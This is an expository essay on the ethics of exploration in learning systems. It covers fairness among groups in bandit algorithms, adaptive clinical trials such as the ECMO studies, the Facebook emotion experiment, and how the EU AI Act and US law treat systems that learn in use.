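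Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents, so a safety record based only on crashes would omit them. Crash counts can also include events the car did nothing to cause. On 16 November 2026 in Phoenix, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction and pushed it into another Waymo, and three people went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Including such crashes is fair if the human benchmark includes them too. But to judge whether a new driving policy is dangerous, an operator needs to track violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, separately from crashes, per kilometre and for each software version.

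## Deciding who bears the cost of exploration

A well-run trial can still be unfair, because the person a system experiments on bears the risk of a worse outcome while most of the benefit goes to others. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. If nobody came later, the system would have no reason to choose anything but the action that looks best for the current user.

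The size of the burden and who bears it depend on the setting. A news reader wastes a click on a headline being tested, but may get better headlines tomorrow. When a lender approves a randomly chosen applicant who scored below its cut-off, the lender bears most of the financial risk, although a borrower who defaults also damages their credit record. A patient who gets the inferior drug in a trial may never benefit from what the trial finds.

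### When one group's presence harms another

Raghavan and colleagues show that a group can be worse off merely because another group uses the same system. In their example, navigation software sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty can reach both. The software can choose a bridge only for these drivers.

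Suppose that over a million trips, drivers arrive on time 50% of the time on one bridge and 49.9% on the other. About 950,000 majority drivers take the top bridge, 47,500 minority drivers have to take the bottom one, and the other 2,500 minority drivers can take either. Routing software that uses a UCB rule has far more data on the top bridge, so the bottom bridge's exploration bonus is more than four times as large, and the software sends the 2,500 over the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, it would have far more data on the bottom bridge and would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is better and helps them when the bottom bridge is better.

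The same bridge is better for everyone who has a choice, so their interests don't conflict. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of trips. The difference between the bridges is too small to detect reliably. Even after 47,500 trips, the standard error of the bottom bridge's estimated rate is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the difference that matters.

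The harm is also tiny. If all 2,500 drivers take the worse bridge, that causes 2.5 extra late arrivals in a million trips. The example depends on a difference that shrinks as the number of trips grows. Baek and Farias point out in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) that if the difference stays fixed and the system runs long enough, the majority's presence can only help, apart from early losses that become negligible. The example disproves the idea that more data always helps everyone, but it isn't evidence that minorities usually lose from sharing a system.

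Variation among cases can also remove the problem. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if every option's features contain a little random noise, a greedy rule serving everyone gives the minority nearly the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve, whether that algorithm serves only the minority or the whole population.

### Dividing the same trials in different ways

Baek and Farias identify a larger and more systematic unfairness. Suppose two groups of patients can take a new drug that has no benefit, though their doctors don't know this. Group A's usual drug has an average benefit of 0.5 and group B's has 0.7, and neither group can take the other's. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1.

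Over 3,000 patients, the Lai–Robbins bound implies that it takes about 64 trials to establish that the new drug is worse than group A's usual one. Group B's usual drug is better than A's, so B would need only about 33. If each group experimented separately, A would lose 64 × 0.5 = 32 units of benefit and B would lose about 23. If they share their results, 64 trials are enough for both, but somebody has to decide who takes part.

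| Division of the 64 trials | A's trials | B's trials | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | 64 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Nash bargaining | 48 | 16 | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Equal losses | 37 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 37 |

The first division produces the least total regret because a member of A gives up less in each trial than a member of B would. But A loses as much as it would have alone, while B learns everything without losing anything. Baek and Farias prove that in the long run every rule with the lowest possible total regret divides exploration this way, so the group whose best option is worst gains nothing from sharing information.

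A standard UCB rule tests the new drug almost only on people in A, even if no one intends it. The rule gives the drug to someone in A whenever the drug's upper bound rises above 0.5. Each trial pushes the bound back down, so it almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which someone in B would get the drug.

The second division uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of what the groups save compared with learning alone. That product is zero under the first division because A saves nothing. Under the second, A saves 8 and B saves about 12. John Nash proved in 1950 that only this solution meets four conditions: no group can save more without another saving less, identical groups get identical treatment, the units of measurement don't affect the result, and neither does removing an option the groups wouldn't have chosen. In Baek and Farias's simulation of this example,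 their bargaining rule raised total regret by 4.7%, somewhat less than the increase calculated from the long-run formula behind the table.

They also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between people. They divided the patients into three racial groups. Under the rule with the lowest total regret, group C would save only 7.6 of the 78.6 units it would lose by learning alone, while group B would save 69.2 of 74.8. Bargaining raised C's saving to 24.6 and lowered B's to 49.4, and the total saving fell by less than 1%. No doctor dosed patients this way; the researchers calculated these figures for a very long run, using a model that they fitted to the records and then treated as correct.

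The principle behind the third division is to minimize the worst-off group's loss. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, develop an algorithm for this and show when sharing helps. Sharing does nothing if the groups have no options in common, but if every group can use every option, it divides the worst-case loss per group by the square root of the number of groups, so four groups halve it.

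Dividing the losses from exploration more fairly usually increases the total. For headlines or advertisements, a loss of 35 units spread over two groups may well be better than a loss of 32 borne by one. If the losses are serious injuries, causing more of them to spread them evenly is hard to defend, and it makes more sense to compensate the people who bear them or to look for volunteers. Baek and Farias likewise leave the decision to the particular application.

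An operator can divide trials among its own users but can't make another organization do its share, and each organization may be tempted to let others explore first. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves that someone who can watch another learner use the UCB algorithm can keep their own regret below a constant, however long both continue. A hospital that waits for other hospitals' results is in much the same position.

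Some "group-fair" bandit methods protect people who want the system to choose them, so they don't address the problem of a patient who may want to avoid being the one who tests a drug. In *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020) treat loan applicants as the arms and aim to give each group an equal chance of selection, or a chance proportional to its size. Their method also assumes that the groups' true average rewards are equal and attributes any observed difference to bias. This may be a reasonable policy, but exploration could help settle whether the averages are in fact equal.

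### What clinical trials require

Medicine has the most developed rules about who may bear the risks of learning. The central rule requires *equipoise*, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* traces the argument to Shaw and Chalmers, who wrote in 1970 that doctors may offer patients a place in a trial only when they are uncertain in this way. Patients must also give informed consent and can leave at any time. An ethics committee reviews the plan in advance, and in many large trials an independent board examines the results as they come in.

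The plan has to include a stopping rule, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference five times at the usual 5% threshold, they will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Researchers therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial at an early check. Most bandit algorithms have no such stopping rule.

Equipoise also weakens as results accumulate. If a new treatment is clearly ahead halfway through a trial, it becomes harder to justify still assigning half the patients to the old one. *Response-adaptive randomization* changes the assignment probabilities as results arrive, so that more patients get the treatment that is doing better. Thompson sampling was the first method of this kind.

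### One baby in the control group

The best-known adaptive trial, and the one critics cite most, took place in Michigan in 1985. Researchers tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of the lungs, on critically ill newborns. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that only one of the 12 babies received the conventional treatment. That baby died, and the 11 who received ECMO survived.

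The researchers used a *randomized play-the-winner* rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. A survival adds a ball for the treatment that the baby received, and a death adds one for the other treatment. Suppose the first baby gets ECMO and survives, and the second gets the conventional treatment and dies. The urn then holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If every later baby on ECMO survives, the probability that the next ten all get it is

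$$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \cdots \times \frac{12}{13} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$$

The lopsided result was therefore not a freak accident. It was a fairly likely consequence of the rule when one treatment works much better.

It was also weak evidence. If the treatments had been equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, there was a 1 in 12 chance, or 8%, that it would be the one on conventional treatment. Many doctors were not convinced, and researchers in Boston ran another trial. They assigned babies to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until four in one group had died, then gave all later babies the other treatment. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of the 29 babies on ECMO survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional treatment. Across four trials, 77% of babies survived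 with ECMO and 44% without it.

Protecting the participants in a trial can increase the burden on people outside it. The Michigan trial had correctly favored the better treatment, and its design protected the babies who took part. But it left so much doubt that other babies received the inferior treatment in later trials.

### The dispute over adaptive allocation

Statisticians still disagree about adaptive allocation. Robertson and colleagues quote one who advises "Just Say No" and others who consider it statistically and ethically superior. Well-known cancer trials such as I-SPY 2 and BATTLE have used it, but it remains rare in medicine, while Thompson sampling has become common in machine learning.

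In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) publish a 2011 defence of the method, written by three of them. They compare designs for testing a treatment that works for 35% of patients when the old one works for 20%. Each design enrols enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last column of the table extends their figures to the first 240 patients, assuming that everyone who arrives after the trial gets the new treatment.

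| Allocation | Patients in the trial | Expected failures in the trial | Expected failures among the first 240 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 219 | 159 | 173 |
| Fixed, two to one for the new treatment | 240 | 168 | 168 |
| Adaptive, based on Thompson sampling | 218 | 152 | 166 |
| Adaptive, Hu and Zhang's method | 210 | 150 | 170 |

Zhu and colleagues count only failures inside the trial, which makes Hu and Zhang's method look best. But part of its advantage comes from enrolling fewer people, and most of those left out would have failed even on the new treatment. Over the same 240 patients, it does slightly worse than a simple two-to-one split. The Thompson-based method does best, but it has only seven fewer failures than equal allocation.

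That saving comes with a risk of drawing the wrong conclusion. If patients who join later are healthier, and more of them get the new treatment because it was ahead, the treatment will look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues also warn that standard tests can find false differences too often after this kind of Thompson-based allocation. With 10,000 future patients, each percentage-point drop in the chance of choosing the right treatment causes an average of 0.01 × 0.15 × 10,000 = 15 extra failures, twice as many as adaptive allocation prevented. With only 300 future patients, it causes less than one. The case for adaptive allocation is therefore strongest for rare diseases, where the people in the trial are a large share of everyone who will benefit.

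### Experiments that software designs

These safeguards assume that a person has designed the experiment. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) consider autonomous experimentation, in which software decides what to try and on whom. They apply three principles from medical research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimizing their risk) and justice (distributing the risk fairly).

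Bird and colleagues argue that deployed learning systems that explore raise problems missed by the debate about ordinary online tests, and that some common remedies don't work well on them. An ethics committee can review a plan to compare two treatments, but a contextual bandit may choose among thousands of combinations of person and action that nobody listed in advance, so the committee can approve only the limits within which the software chooses. Letting people opt out protects their autonomy, but it also shifts the burden of exploration onto those who stay, and if one group opts out more often, the system learns less about that group.

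Some researchers consider it urgent to decide who bears the risks of exploration in transport and healthcare, because people depend on these services and can't easily avoid them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system, citing cars that collect training data on public roads. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points to trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Formal consent would mean little there, because people who depend on aid can hardly refuse to take part.

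### Facebook and the untested alternative

The best-known dispute over an online experiment is about a study Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. It changed the news feeds of 689,003 people, leaving out some posts with positive words for some users and some posts with negative words for others. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

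Critics objected that Facebook had tried to change people's moods without telling them. Users had accepted the site's general terms but hadn't agreed to this study and couldn't opt out. The main US regulation on research with human subjects, the Common Rule, applies chiefly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, so it didn't bind Facebook. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. Defenders of the study said that the effect was tiny and that Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw.

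In a 2015 post for the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer turned that reply into a general argument about what she calls the *A/B illusion*. People object when a company randomly gives half its customers policy A and half policy B, but not when it gives everyone A on a hunch. Giving everyone A exposes more people to it, and the company learns less. If Facebook had changed everyone's feed and complaints had then risen by 3%, nobody could have told whether the feed or that month's news was responsible.

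The argument is convincing when a company could reasonably give either policy to everyone. It is weaker when one option already looks worse, and exploring systems are designed to try such options. It also doesn't remove the need for consent when the possible harm is serious, because imposing a dangerous policy on everyone would be wrong too. The Facebook study is an intermediate case. The risk to most people was very small, but the company could have told users about the study afterwards and excluded anyone who objected, without much effect on the research.

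### The law on systems that learn in use

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, a category that can include software for hiring or credit scoring. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't require exploration, but a lender that never sees outcomes for the people it rejects would find it hard to show that it had dealt with the problem. It is less clear whether the article covers a bank that retrains its model every few months and releases each result as a new version.

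Under the EU AI Act as published in 2024, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Operators can check the consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

The Act is more specific about real-world tests before release. Articles 60 and 61 generally require informed consent, limit a test to six months with one possible extension, and require that the operator can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions don't apply to exploration by a system already on the market.

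Exploring by group can itself be discrimination under US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and it protects majority groups as well as minorities. It also forbids them to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. The UCB model in the résumé study included race and gender among the features that determined its bonus, so an employer that used it would take a considerable legal risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly restricts lenders, with an exception for special programmes that help disadvantaged borrowers. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed barring for-profit lenders from basing these programmes on race or sex.

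Doing nothing also carries legal risk, because Title VII restricts neutral practices that disproportionately exclude one group without a business need. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it didn't change the statute, and applicants can still sue.

The safest approach is usually to give every rejected applicant the same chance of selection and compare groups only afterwards. But if a group makes up 7% of rejected applicants, an employer who doesn't sample each group separately needs about 1,430 random trials to get 100 from that group.

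For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the product. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't fall. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the developer specified at the initial assessment. An approved plan covers changes to the software, but it doesn't permit giving patients a treatment in order to learn from the result, which may fall under the separate rules for clinical investigations.

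### What a reviewer should ask to see

Because the law leaves much of this open, an organization should have someone outside the development team review a plan before live exploration begins. The table shows the kind of answer a reviewer could accept from a bank that wants to approve some applicants just below its cut-off.

| What to ask for | An acceptable answer from the bank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The trial will show whether to lower the cut-off, and existing records can't settle this |
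| Limits | The bank will make at most 500 loans of \$1,000 each, and none to people who already have serious debts |
| Exposed people | Everyone in the band has the same 2% chance of selection, and the bank will report results by group |
| Compensation or recourse | Borrowers in difficulty can pause payments, and a named employee handles complaints |
| Stopping rule | The trial ends after 500 loans, or earlier if defaults pass a level fixed in advance, and the reviewer can stop it at any time |

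The reviewer should also ask what the bank will do with each possible result. If the bank would keep the same cut-off even if most of the 500 borrowers repaid, the trial has no purpose that could justify the risk to them.

Self-driving cars also expose pedestrians and other drivers to risk, and the company can't ask them for consent. Releasing the software in stages reduces their risk, and insurance can compensate those who are injured, but most of the people exposed will get nothing directly in return. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that research ethics may therefore require companies to share some of their driving data with the public.
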